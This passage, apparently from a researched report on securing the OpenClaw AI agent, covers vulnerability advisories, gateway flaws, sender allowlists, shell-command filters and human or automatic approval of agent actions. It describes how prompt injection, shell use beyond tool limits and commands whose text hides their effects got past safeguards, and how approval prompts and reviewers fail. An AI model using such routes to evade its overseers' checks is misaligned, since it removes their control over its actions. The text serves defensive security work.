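- Access control and least privilege: 27%
- Isolation, such as containers and virtual machines: 17%
- Monitoring and audit logs: 14%
- Checking skills and plugins before trusting them: 12%
- Better handling of credentials: 10%
- Human approval of risky actions: 10%
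- Limits on network exposure: 10%

One person advised giving the agent its own GitHub token that could only propose changes, so that a mistake couldn't alter the project directly.

The order of this list reflects what people recommend, and nobody measured whether those who followed the advice had fewer incidents. Access leads both lists, which is unsurprising because the remedies come from replies to the same posts. It is more useful to infer that users keep recommending safeguards because the program doesn't supply them. Akhond and colleagues argue that developers should build these controls into the agent, where they would also benefit people who never read the forums.

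They also distinguish problems with established solutions from those that arise from how agents are designed. Secrets, network exposure, resource limits and monitoring belong to the first group and account for 18% of the instances. A small team can make progress on these with ordinary engineering, such as spending limits and logs. Access, injection and execution are harder because a model's output can trigger privileged actions, and some fixes require redesign. A sensible plan would schedule a few of the easier repairs alongside the redesign.

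### Comparing measures under identical attacks

Counts of flaws can suggest where to work, but they don't show which defence would help most. An experiment could, by adding one defence at a time and repeating the same attacks. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, designed such an experiment around five families of measures:

- *Execution policy*: extra confirmation before high-impact actions such as shell commands.
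- *Prompt isolation*: filtering untrusted messages and keeping them apart from critical reasoning.
- *Skill governance*: allowlists and signature checks for add-ons.
- *Containment*: containers and operating-system rules that confine the agent.
- *Network exposure*: authenticated gateways and safer default connections.

One metric for the size of an attack surface starts with a list of the entry points into the system. For each entry point, it multiplies four numbers between 0 and 1: the chance that an attack succeeds, the share of the system the attack then reaches, the privilege it gains, and how long the entry point is likely to stay unrepaired. The sum of these products is the size of the attack surface. This metric resembles the ranking by reach, privilege and reliance, but adds time. An entry point that scores 0.5 on all four contributes about 0.06, and halving any one of the numbers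 halves that contribution.

The design compares each hardened system with the original under the same attacks, settings and random seed. A measure passes only if it shrinks the attack surface, reduces unauthorised gains in privilege and lowers the failure rate at every trust boundary. The last condition excludes measures that move a problem from one boundary to another. The design also includes a score for whether two measures complement each other or overlap.

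Jamshidi and colleagues published results only for the defences combined, so their study can't show whether containment, for example, helps more than skill governance. A small project could use that comparison when choosing what to secure first.

On average, the combined defences reduced both the attack success rate and the boundary failure rate by 0.10. The attack success rate fell from 0.37 to 0.28 for GPT-5.2, from 0.35 to 0.22 for Llama-4-Maverick and from 0.31 to 0.19 for DeepSeek-R1. (The abstract mislabels the three starting figures as success rates of the defences.) The agent completed a smaller share of legitimate tasks, 0.89 instead of 0.93, and the median delay rose from 420 to 468 milliseconds. These drawbacks are modest, but between 19% and 28% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model.

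The defences worked best against messages that tried to change the agent's role, but made almost no difference against hidden instructions like those in the fake delivery notice. The figures for privilege are inconsistent. One comparison shows the average unauthorised gain falling from 0.21 to 0.09, while the summary of results gives a reduction of only 0.02.

The team tested one measure separately, a voting rule for systems in which several agents propose actions. If the system acts whenever any agent proposes something, each additional agent gives the attacker another chance. The attack's success rate against one agent was 0.24, so the chance of it succeeding against at least one of seven independent agents would be 1 − 0.76⁷, or about 0.85. The measured rate was 0.86. Requiring at least half the agents to agree lowered it to 0.48.

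That supports requiring agreement, but the size of the benefit is doubtful. If each of the seven agents failed 24% of the time, as the single agent did, an average of 1.7 would fail per trial. For at least four to fail in 48% of trials and at least one in 86%, the average must be at least 2.3. Either the agents in the voting test failed more often than the single agent, or the figures describe different conditions. Seven agents were also more vulnerable than one under either rule, so a single agent was the safest option in the test.

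The individual families have not been compared, so any order has to be based on advisories and complaints, which are weaker evidence. They favour first controlling who can reach the agent, because the gateway and channels account for half the advisories and access is the most common complaint. Securing the container should follow closely, given its share of severe flaws and the poor result for sandbox escape.

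### Moving code out of the core

A team can also reduce its workload by removing code. Steinberger wrote that OpenClaw had spent several months shrinking its core and moving functions into *plugins*, packages of code that the program loads to add features. Steinberger expected this to reduce the attack surface and the number of outside packages to depend on, and to make the trust boundary clearer. A maliciously altered package, for example, would have fewer ways to reach a user.

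Moving a component into a plugin protects people who don't install it. Suppose the project does this with its adapter for Twitch, a video-streaming service. Someone who talks to the agent only through WhatsApp would no longer have the Twitch code on their computer, so a flaw in it couldn't hurt them. The program that Suwansathit and colleagues studied has 15 channel adapters, and a quarter of all advisories were about channels, so most people could do without a lot of risky code.

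Moving the Twitch adapter to a plugin changes very little for a person who uses Twitch. The same strangers can still send messages to the adapter, and a flaw in it can do the same damage unless the plugin runs with fewer privileges than the core. The version of OpenClaw that Suwansathit and colleagues examined gave add-ons the operator's level of trust, with no sandbox between a loaded skill and the code that runs commands, so moving code to a plugin made it optional but did not restrict what it could do.

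Moving a function out of the core and into a plugin can also add risk if outsiders take over its maintenance. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an automated scanner on 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and flagged 8,126 of them, or 26%, as vulnerable. In the paper's own validation, about one flag in eight was wrong, and the scanner missed some flaws. Skills that included scripts had roughly twice the odds of a flaw as skills made only of instructions. The 26% isn't an estimate of the risk from shrinking the core, because OpenClaw's maintainers could continue to review the plugins they split off. But it does suggest that moving a privileged function to a marketplace isn't enough to secure it.

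How much code a typical installation loads before and after the change, and what privileges that code has, would be better evidence of the change's effect on security than the number of flaws in the core. Steinberger gave no figures for the amount of code or its privileges. The number of flaws in the core could fall because the next flaw in the Twitch adapter would count against a plugin instead. Advisories about plugins and skills had already grown fourfold between February and April, faster than for any other component with findings in February.

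Functions that few people use and that strangers can reach are the most worthwhile to remove. Before moving many of them into plugins, the project should secure the installer and loader, because every plugin passes through both. The seven plugin and skill advisories from February included a critical installation flaw that let files be placed outside their intended folder and a high-severity flaw in how plugin code was loaded.

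## Early hardening: default settings and control of who can reach the agent

For its first two months OpenClaw attracted little attention, and Steinberger could have changed almost any setting without upsetting anyone. The program could already run shell commands sent through WhatsApp. In the last week of January 2026, people began installing it in large numbers. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* recorded about 1,000 installations visible from the internet at the start of that growth and more than 21,000 less than a week later.

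*Hardening* means changing code or settings so that fewer attacks are possible or each does less damage. Much of it concerns *defaults*, the settings a program uses until someone chooses others.

### Three waves of advisories

Most of the security reports came after many people were already using the project. The table sets the three waves of advisories counted by Suwansathit and colleagues beside the project's GitHub stars near the end of each wave. The star counts come from Willison and from Li and colleagues.

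| Period in 2026 | New advisories | Advisories per day | GitHub stars near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 | 196,000 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 | over 224,000 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 | 335,000 to 360,000 |

Of the 470 advisories, 397 (84%) came after 16 February, when the project already had almost 200,000 stars.

These figures don't show how many flaws early hardening would have prevented. Popularity attracted the researchers, and some advisories may concern code written during the spring. A fair test would need an equally popular agent secured before launch. But the dates do show that maintainers made most of these repairs when many people were already running the program, which made some of them harder.

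### What a late change costs

Telegram gives every account a permanent number. People can also choose a username, which they can later change or give up. OpenClaw's Telegram adapter accepted either as proof of identity, the same mistake as in the Nextcloud Talk adapter. If an operator had permitted "@alice" and Alice later gave it up, whoever claimed the username next could give the agent orders.

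Before launch, deleting the lines that matched usernames would have fixed this. By February, operators had usernames in their settings, and deleting those lines alone would have locked out people they had chosen to admit. Maintainers therefore also wrote a repair tool that looks up the numeric ID behind each username on Telegram and rewrites the settings to use it. The tool can't check whether that account belongs to the person the operator meant to admit, so if a username had already changed hands, it would presumably admit the new holder permanently.

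Name matching is also still available. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* lists a setting that turns it back on for eight channels, including Discord, Slack and Microsoft Teams. The setting's name begins with "dangerously", which is a clear warning, but maintainers still have to support the weaker check.

Safe defaults in the first release also protect people who never install an update, which matters because fixes reach users slowly. OpenClaw's release of 29 January fixed three serious flaws just as the project was becoming popular. Techzine reported that most of the installations researchers had identified were still running older versions. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenClaw had no central way to update them, so each operator had to do it.

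### When to start

Some security choices take almost no extra work while a developer is writing the code, so they are worth making even though most open-source projects never become popular. For example, matching a Telegram user's permanent numeric ID takes no more work than matching a username. Suwansathit and colleagues found that none of the channel repairs they examined needed new cryptography, and that the correct method had been available when the developers first wrote the adapters. A full audit of every new agent is harder to justify, because a developer who spends months securing a weekend project will probably have wasted the time.

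Work that takes more time or money can wait until the stakes rise, such as when the agent first gets shell access, the project first publishes an installer for the general public or opens a market for add-ons, or a company starts using the agent. These events are better triggers than a target number of users because each one changes what an attacker could gain or who could get hurt.

OpenClaw's history shows that some of these triggers come with little warning. Shell access came about two months before the rapid growth, but according to Li and colleagues, the ClawHub marketplace opened at the same time as the final renaming, when the growth had already started. Within weeks, employees were using OpenClaw at work, often without their companies' knowledge. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, warned in February that developers were installing it where their IT departments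 couldn't see it. A maintainer waiting for the first company user might therefore never have noticed one.

Shell access is therefore the most useful trigger for the first security measures. By the first release that can run commands, the gateway should listen only on the local machine and require a token, and the adapters should identify people by permanent IDs. An outside review could wait until there is a public installer, and checks on add-ons until there is a marketplace. This order is based largely on one project's experience, but the early steps take so little work that they are worth doing even if nobody installs the program.

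### Listening only on the local machine

A program that accepts network connections listens on one or more of the computer's addresses. The *loopback* address, 127.0.0.1, can be reached only from the same computer. If the gateway listens only there, someone on another computer can't connect to it directly, even to try a password.

On an ordinary computer, OpenClaw listens on loopback by default. Inside a container, it listens on every address because connections from outside the container wouldn't get through otherwise. The operator's network settings for the container then determine whether strangers can reach it. Docker forwards traffic to containers through its own rules, so a firewall rule for the computer itself may have no effect, and the operator may mistakenly believe that the port is closed.

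Operators have often exposed the gateway to the internet themselves. In a case from 25 January that MITRE investigated, a security researcher found hundreds of control pages on the internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications from the configuration file, and gained full administrator rights inside the container by typing requests into the agent's chat window.

OpenClaw recommends the narrowest form of remote access that meets the operator's needs. For personal use, this can be an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that ends on the operator's own computer. The gateway can then keep listening only on loopback.

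A gateway can also reveal information by announcing itself to nearby devices, as many printers do. OpenClaw's most detailed announcement includes the program's installation path, which often contains the user's name. The default announcement now omits the path, and on most systems announcements are off unless the operator turns them on.

Listening on loopback leaves one large gap because the user's web browser runs on the same computer and runs code from every website the user visits. Both gateway flaws described next depended on this gap.

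### Tokens and passwords

The gateway requires a token or a password from each client, or accepts an identity from a sign-in server that the operator trusts. OpenClaw generates a token during setup, even for local use. If no login method is configured, the gateway refuses connections. It also rejects blank tokens, example tokens copied from the documentation, and the words "undefined" and "null", which a faulty script might supply.

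This control failed in CVE-2026-25253 because OpenClaw could be tricked into revealing the token. Its control page, which runs in the user's browser, took the gateway's address from the link that opened the page, didn't check it, and sent the saved token there as soon as the page loaded. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that a crafted link could make the page send the token to an attacker, who could use it to change the sandbox and tool settings and run commands. Restricting the gateway to loopback didn't help, because the victim's own browser made the connection. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected.

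The control page was not the only place where outside data could decide where a credential was sent. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the same fault in a tool that let the model choose the gateway's address. Maintainers fixed it by checking the address against a short list built from the operator's settings. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) recorded the fault again in the code that forwards messaging actions. There the model could choose only an address on the same computer, which limits who could collect the credentials. Maintainers had now fixed much the same mistake in three places, and developers would have fewer chances to repeat it if a single function both checked the address and sent the credentials.

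Authentication also has to cover every part of the gateway. OSV's *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v* (2026) describes a medium-severity flaw in which anyone who could reach the gateway could read the control page's startup settings without a token, even when authentication was on. A safer design requires the token everywhere and makes developers list any exceptions.

### Which website is connecting

When a web page opens a connection, the browser adds an *Origin* header that identifies the page's website. For ordinary requests, browsers stop one website from reading another's replies without permission. They don't apply that rule to WebSockets, the long-lived connections that OpenClaw's gateway uses, so the gateway has to check the header itself.

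Luz, who leads research at Oasis Security, found that the gateway checked it only for clients that identified themselves as the control page or the web chat. Other clients, such as the command-line program, don't run in a browser, so a check had seemed unnecessary for them. But the gateway relied on clients' own descriptions of themselves, so a malicious web page could avoid the check by claiming to be the command-line program.

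Because the gateway trusted any connection from the user's own computer, it also approved new devices from there without asking the user and didn't limit wrong passwords. It locked out callers from other addresses for five minutes after ten attempts in a minute. In a laboratory test, Luz's team made more than 300 guesses a second from a web page, fast enough to try 10,000 common passwords in about half a minute.

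The attack depended on guessing, so it threatened people who had chosen their own password far more than those who had kept the long random token. In early 2026, Chrome, Edge and most configurations of Firefox allowed the connections the attack needed, while Safari blocked them. OpenClaw rated the flaw as high severity and released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of the report. CVE-2026-25253, which maintainers had fixed a month earlier, is a separate flaw that also let a website take over a gateway that listened only on loopback.

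Each of the three rules had a sensible purpose, since command-line programs don't have a website, local devices are usually the owner's, and a lockout could shut owners out of their own machine. The mistake was to treat every connection from the user's computer as if it came from the user. The gateway now limits failed logins from web pages even on loopback, and counts them separately for each website. Other local programs face a growing delay but are never locked out. OpenClaw acknowledges that this delay won't stop an attacker who can open many local connections at once.

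### Pairing a device

A new phone or browser creates a cryptographic key and asks to join the gateway. The operator approves the request once, and the device later uses the key to prove it is the same device. A stolen token alone should therefore not be enough to add a new device from elsewhere.

Automatic approval of local connections undermined this protection in the flaw that Luz found. OpenClaw still automatically approves direct loopback connections, which come from the same computer, but devices on the home network or a private network need approval. The gateway also no longer treats a request as local if its headers show that a proxy, a server that passes on other people's traffic, has forwarded it. Otherwise, a proxy on the same computer could make every visitor from the internet look like a local user.

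As a result, a program already running on the computer may be able to pair itself without the user noticing. This fits OpenClaw's assumption that the gateway's host is trustworthy, but it makes pairing a weak defense against malware.

OpenClaw can automatically approve requests to join from some other computers. The gateway logs in to the computer over SSH, using access the operator already has, and reads the device's key. It approves the request only if that key matches the one in the request, so being on the same network is not enough. This check is much safer than the loopback rule because the other computer has to prove that it holds the right key.

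### Lists of permitted senders

According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, the agent by default sends a pairing code to anyone who isn't on a channel's allowlist. It ignores that person's messages until the operator approves the code, which expires after an hour. Each channel can have at most three pending requests, so a stranger can't overwhelm the operator with them.

Operators can instead refuse all strangers or admit everyone. To admit everyone, they must both choose the open setting and add an asterisk to the allowlist, which makes it harder to do by accident. Separate rules for group chats control which groups the agent accepts, who can give it orders there, and whether they must mention it by name.

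Besides using a changeable name, an attacker can get past an allowlist by forging the sender's identity. Many messaging services deliver messages by calling the adapter's web address, and they sign each call to prove where it came from. If an adapter doesn't verify the signature, anyone who finds the address can send a message that appears to come from a permitted person.

The adapter for Twilio, a service for phone calls and text messages, had an exception that skipped signature checks for some local connections. Suwansathit and colleagues note that its documentation called the exception "less secure". This understates the risk, because without a verified signature the sender's number does not prove who is calling or texting.

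Even a sound allowlist controls only who can trigger the agent. By default, the model still receives quoted messages and earlier thread messages from people who aren't on the list. When a permitted user replies to a stranger's message, the stranger's text enters the prompt unless the operator filters it out.

### When a check cannot finish

An access check sometimes lacks the information it needs, perhaps because a list is empty or a password is unavailable. A program *fails closed* if it then refuses access and *fails open* if it grants access.

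An empty allowlist could mean either that nobody may reach the agent or that no restriction applies. OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026) describes a flaw in the BlueBubbles adapter, which connects OpenClaw to Apple's iMessage. When the list was empty, neither the pairing rule nor the allowlist worked, and strangers could message the agent.

Lists of forbidden actions tend to leave gaps as a program grows, because anything missing from the list is allowed. Such a gap let a model change the gateway's protected settings. Developers maintained a list of forbidden settings by hand, and according to OSV, nobody added sensitive new settings to it as the program gained them. A list of permitted changes has since replaced it, so a forgotten setting stays locked. Someone who needs to change that setting may report the problem, whereas an attacker who finds an unlocked setting has no reason to tell anyone.

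An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Network exposure* describes the same principle for credentials. If the operator keeps the gateway's token in a separate password store and the gateway can't retrieve it, the gateway refuses access rather than trying another credential. A broken password store can therefore lock out the owner, which seems acceptable for a program that can run any command.

OpenClaw doesn't apply the principle everywhere. Slash commands (short orders such as those that change a session's settings) are effectively open on a channel if its allowlist is empty and the operator hasn't made a separate list for commands. The rules on direct messages still apply first. But an operator has to know that an empty list means different things in different places, and it would be safer if an empty list always allowed nobody.

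### Counting exposed installations

Several security companies have tried to count installations that anyone on the internet can reach. Modat started from computers that advertised their presence, while Censys searched for the title of the control page. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* gave a total from almost two weeks of scanning by Bitsight. Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) reported a count by SecurityScorecard. VentureBeat published a figure that Etay Maor of Cato Networks looked up during an interview, and CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gave a count and the exact search behind it.

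| Date in 2026 | Count | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 88 | Reachable control pages among 1,487 computers that announced themselves | Modat |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Web pages with either of two titles used by the control page | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | Installations seen during the whole period | Cruz |
| 12 February (published) | over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's scans | Constantinescu |
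| 24 March | about 500,000 | Live search on Censys, search terms not given | VentureBeat |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys search for OpenClaw on four ports, recent scans only | CyberDesserts |

Growth explains part of the range, particularly between January and February, but it can't easily explain the last two rows. Both figures came from Censys, a week apart, and the later one is about an eighth of the earlier one. More than 400,000 installations are unlikely to have vanished in that week. The March figure of 500,000 may come from a broader search that included old records, several services on one computer, or pages that merely resembled OpenClaw, but outsiders can't check this without the search terms.

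Every method also has a source of error. A search by page title stops working when the project changes its name, as OpenClaw had just done twice, and a search on four ports misses operators who chose a different port. A two-week total includes computers that were online for only one of the weeks.

CyberDesserts concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% since February by comparing a count of 63,070 with an earlier one of 135,000. The two counts come from different companies' scans, so the size of the fall is doubtful, though some operators probably did close their ports after the bad publicity. The count of 63,070 is the most useful for future comparisons because anyone with access to Censys can repeat the search.

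An attacker can't necessarily take over an exposed installation. Censys noted that most of the control pages it found still required a token. VentureBeat cites a SecurityScorecard estimate that 15,200 installations had a known flaw that lets outsiders run commands, far fewer than most of the totals above.

Installations that internet scans cannot detect can still be attacked. The malicious link and the flaw that Luz found both worked against such gateways. As CyberDesserts points out, closing a port removes an installation from the count of exposed installations without changing what the agent can do.

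### Strict about entry, lenient about commands

OpenClaw's *Security* describes the current defaults as "conservative", which is mostly fair for control of who can reach the agent. On an ordinary computer, the gateway listens on loopback, strangers on most channels receive a pairing code, and the agent responds only in groups on its allowlist. The exceptions OpenClaw names are containers, where the gateway listens more widely, and a few workplace channels, which trust everyone in the workspace.

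The defaults are much looser once someone has access to the agent, since commands need no approval and the sandbox is off. OpenClaw calls the lack of approval prompts a deliberate choice for a gateway with one trusted operator. This is understandable, because the operator could type the same commands by hand, and an agent that stops to ask for permission can't finish a task while the operator is asleep.

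Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, put insecure defaults and excessive privileges first among seven risks. They argue that people without technical training may not understand the danger, may not know which settings would reduce it, and may be unable to change them even with instructions. Optional protections therefore mostly help experts, who need them least. The team built a skill called Aegis4All that checks and repairs an installation, but users have to know about the problem before they would look for the skill.

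The critics have the better case here. OpenClaw attracted so many people partly because it took little skill to install, so its developers can't reasonably expect users to set up their own defences. Having a trusted operator also doesn't protect an agent against hidden instructions like those in the fake delivery notice.

A sandbox seems a better default than approval prompts because it doesn't interrupt anyone. But OpenClaw's sandbox relies on Docker, which many ordinary users don't have and might struggle to install. The project could at least turn the sandbox on wherever Docker is already installed.

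Other projects have chosen tighter defaults. NanoClaw uses containers from the start, and Nvidia's NemoClaw gives OpenClaw a sandbox, enforced policies and limits on outgoing network traffic. These projects show that a confined agent is practical to build, but OpenClaw might have spread more slowly with the same restrictions, since the ease of giving it full access was clearly part of its appeal.

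### The built-in audit

Operators can check their settings with the command *openclaw security audit*. It looks for settings that are more dangerous together than separately, such as a chat room open to strangers and an agent that can run commands. It also checks for weak passwords, private files that other accounts can read, and plugins that load without an explicit list. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* gives each finding a severity. For example, a configuration folder that any account can change is critical, while one that only members of the user's group can change gets a warning.

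OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* advises operators to fix open access to a powerful agent first. It lists exposure to the public internet second, as a problem to fix immediately, followed by remote control of the browser, file permissions and plugins.

Some of the most useful checks find settings that appear to protect the system but don't. An operator might configure the sandbox but never turn it on, or ban the tools that edit files while leaving a shell that can also edit them. These mistakes are easy to make in a program with so many options, and hard to notice because the agent still works normally.

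By default, the audit only reads files and settings. OpenClaw's *Security CLI* describes a deeper mode that also contacts the running gateway and includes checks supplied by plugins. A repair option changes open groups to allowlists and tightens file permissions. It leaves most other settings alone, which avoids breaking a working installation but also means it doesn't turn on the sandbox or approval prompts.

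The audit warns about unrestricted commands, but OpenClaw tells operators that allowing them is the chosen default and that they should tighten it only if their threat model requires it. An expert can act on that advice, but the users Zheng and colleagues have in mind probably don't have a threat model and may reasonably conclude that they can ignore the warning.

A settings audit can't find most faults in the program itself. CVE-2026-25253 worked even against a gateway that had a strong token and listened only on loopback. The flaw that Luz reported also affected gateways set up as documented. The current warning about passwords shorter than 24 characters would have helped with that flaw, though, because a long random password is much harder to guess.

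## Restricting what the agent may do: permissions, approvals and credentials

Restricting who can use an agent doesn't limit what it does for authorized users, or what it does when one of them asks it to read an email containing malicious instructions. Four other controls can limit each tool call: the list of tools the agent has, the rules on shell commands, a person's approval, and the permissions of the password or token that the call uses.

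### Which tools the agent has

The runtime controls which tools the model can call and can refuse any other request. An operator can give different tools to different agents, channels and tasks. A person's agent in a family group chat might only need to read a calendar and reply, while their private agent runs commands. A nightly news summary needs web search but no access to email.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix small bugs and open pull requests on GitHub, but wants a person to decide what to merge. The developer can give the agent tools for reading code, running tests and opening pull requests, and leave out the tool for merging, but this is enough only if the agent has no shell. With a shell and a GitHub token, the agent can merge a pull request by sending a request directly to GitHub.

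*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents, mostly coding agents, misusing files. In 77 of the reports, the shell gave the agent a way around restrictions on its other tools. For example, an agent that couldn't open a file with its reading tool could print it with a shell command.

The developer therefore needs GitHub to block the merge. A narrower token isn't enough, because GitHub's permission to push changes to a repository also covers merging. One solution is to give the agent its own account and its own copy of the repository. The agent can write to the copy and propose changes from there, but it can't write to the original. Another is to require someone else's approval for every merge into the main branch. Both fail if the developer's own GitHub login is stored where the agent's shell can access it. Even when they work,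 every fix has to wait until someone has time to review it.

The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. By default, the agents can edit files in the user's project without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home folder, because changing a configuration file could loosen their permissions. They can read files without approval. That suits a research project, but it is riskier for a personal agent, which could read a bank statement and send it to someone.

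People without technical training may not know from a tool's name what it can do. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, so that one plain rule can cover many tools. In a simulated test, the program let through 14% of the tools that a ban should have stopped, and Yan considers it too unreliable to serve as a security boundary on its own.

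### Judging a command by its text

The shell is the hardest tool to restrict because it can do almost anything. Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw's handling of a shell command into three phases: comparing the command's text with an allowlist, looking up any approval, and executing the command. OpenClaw can ask the operator about any command that isn't on the list, and with its example settings, it refuses the command if nobody is available to answer. These restrictions are off by default.

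Checking a command against the allowlist means predicting from its text what it will do, but the same action can be written in many ways. The shell may rewrite the text before running it, a permitted program may start another one, and an option may have several spellings. Between 22 and 24 February 2026, maintainers fixed three flaws of this kind. One fix required a new module because the existing code couldn't handle a program that contains many others.

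One command can also have many effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a software project containing a malicious package. The package's build script reads the user's login key and changes the shell's settings, while the approval prompt shows only an ordinary build command. In 52 of their reports, a filter checked the text of a command and missed its effect. More rules would close particular gaps, but they would also add code that could contain mistakes, and these filters are already large. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has 120 default rules in about 4,700 lines of code.

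Saved approvals fail when people approve too much at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that allowed some shell commands to run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows anything.

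OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact request and, when possible, to one file. If it can't identify a single file, an approval isn't enough to run the command. According to TechSpot, one-time approvals in version 2.0 also expire when an automation's behaviour changes. But OpenClaw describes its allowlist and approvals as guardrails, and tells operators to use sandboxes and separate machines for strong boundaries.

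Sturdier designs restrict the action itself. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running permitted commands without a shell. The runtime would pass the program's name and each argument directly to the operating system, leaving no text for a shell to reinterpret. The agent could then no longer chain commands in one line, which programmers do constantly, and a permitted program that can itself run code would still be dangerous.

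A purpose-built tool can be narrower still. For example, a tool for archiving email can accept only a message ID and archive only that message, whatever the model writes. But someone has to build a tool for every job, and an agent with only such tools can't do tasks they don't cover.

Operating-system permissions apply to every command the agent runs. If the agent runs under its own user account and that account can't open a folder of tax returns, the system refuses access however the command is written. The operator has to decide which folders to share with that account and update the permissions when a task needs another folder.

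Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo it, and the system can prompt the user before the agent opens sensitive files. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, but they remained in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less.

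A staging area like the one in YoloFS seems to protect against accidental deletion better than a longer list of forbidden commands. But YoloFS works only on Linux, and no staging area can take back a message the agent has sent or a password it has leaked.

### Asking a person first

The program can ask for a person's approval before taking an action that can't be undone. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* tested an approval layer for OpenClaw with 47 attack scenarios and six models. The layer allowed known harmless commands and checked the rest for signs of danger, such as attempts to read login keys or hide a command in an encoded string. Under the strict policy used in the tests, medium- and high-risk actions needed a person's approval, and the layer refused critical actions by default. If nobody answered an approval request in time, the layer refused the action.

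| Model | Attacks stopped without the layer | Attacks stopped with the layer | Extra attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 |

Without the layer, 156 of 282 attacks across the six models succeeded. The layer reduced that number for every model, but it stopped only 18 attacks in total, or about 12%. With DeepSeek, 38 of the 47 attacks still worked. An operator would have gained far more by choosing a different model. The layer also judged each tool call separately, so it could miss an attack spread over several harmless-looking steps.

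These tests also did not involve real people deciding whether to approve actions. They measured how often the layer flagged something suspicious, but a person who sees the prompt may still approve the action.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

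The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing prompts with an automatic reviewer. But independent research is consistent with the result. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% still said so.

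Developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others), even after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. More warnings are therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

Yan got better results from 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the actions that went too far. When a model screened the actions first and passed only the doubtful ones to the user, people stopped 53.9%.

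Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests, written in plain language, whereas many of Anthropic's testers saw dozens of technical commands. The two studies also used different tasks and kinds of bad action, so the number and wording of the prompts may not explain all of the difference in their results. It still makes sense for an agent to ask rarely and to describe the consequence instead of the command.

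A third group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group stopped only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Such rules save effort only when people choose "allow" or "never", and the group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. Its members then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that the program asked them about.

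Designers can also change what people approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) distinguishes approval of single actions, of whole plans, and of requests for wider access. Some programs let the user edit an action before approving it. People seem to review plans more carefully, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them, but many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety. An approved plan also protects the user only if the program makes the agent keep to it.

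*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving requests because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. A program therefore shouldn't stop asking just because a user has approved ten requests in a row. The study also suggests that the approval prompt show whether the user could recover from the action, which would help people save their attention for the actions that matter.

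In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automatic reviewer the default in Claude Code. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. In a separate test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with invented scenarios. After improvements, the reviewer still missed 7% of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Steinberger writes on OpenClaw's website that its operators can get a similar check on each action by running Codex inside OpenClaw through a plugin.

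An automatic reviewer uses extra computing power and sometimes blocks legitimate work. It is probably worth using for most operators, as long as the program refuses a few actions outright and still asks a person about rare, irreversible ones.

### The deleted inbox

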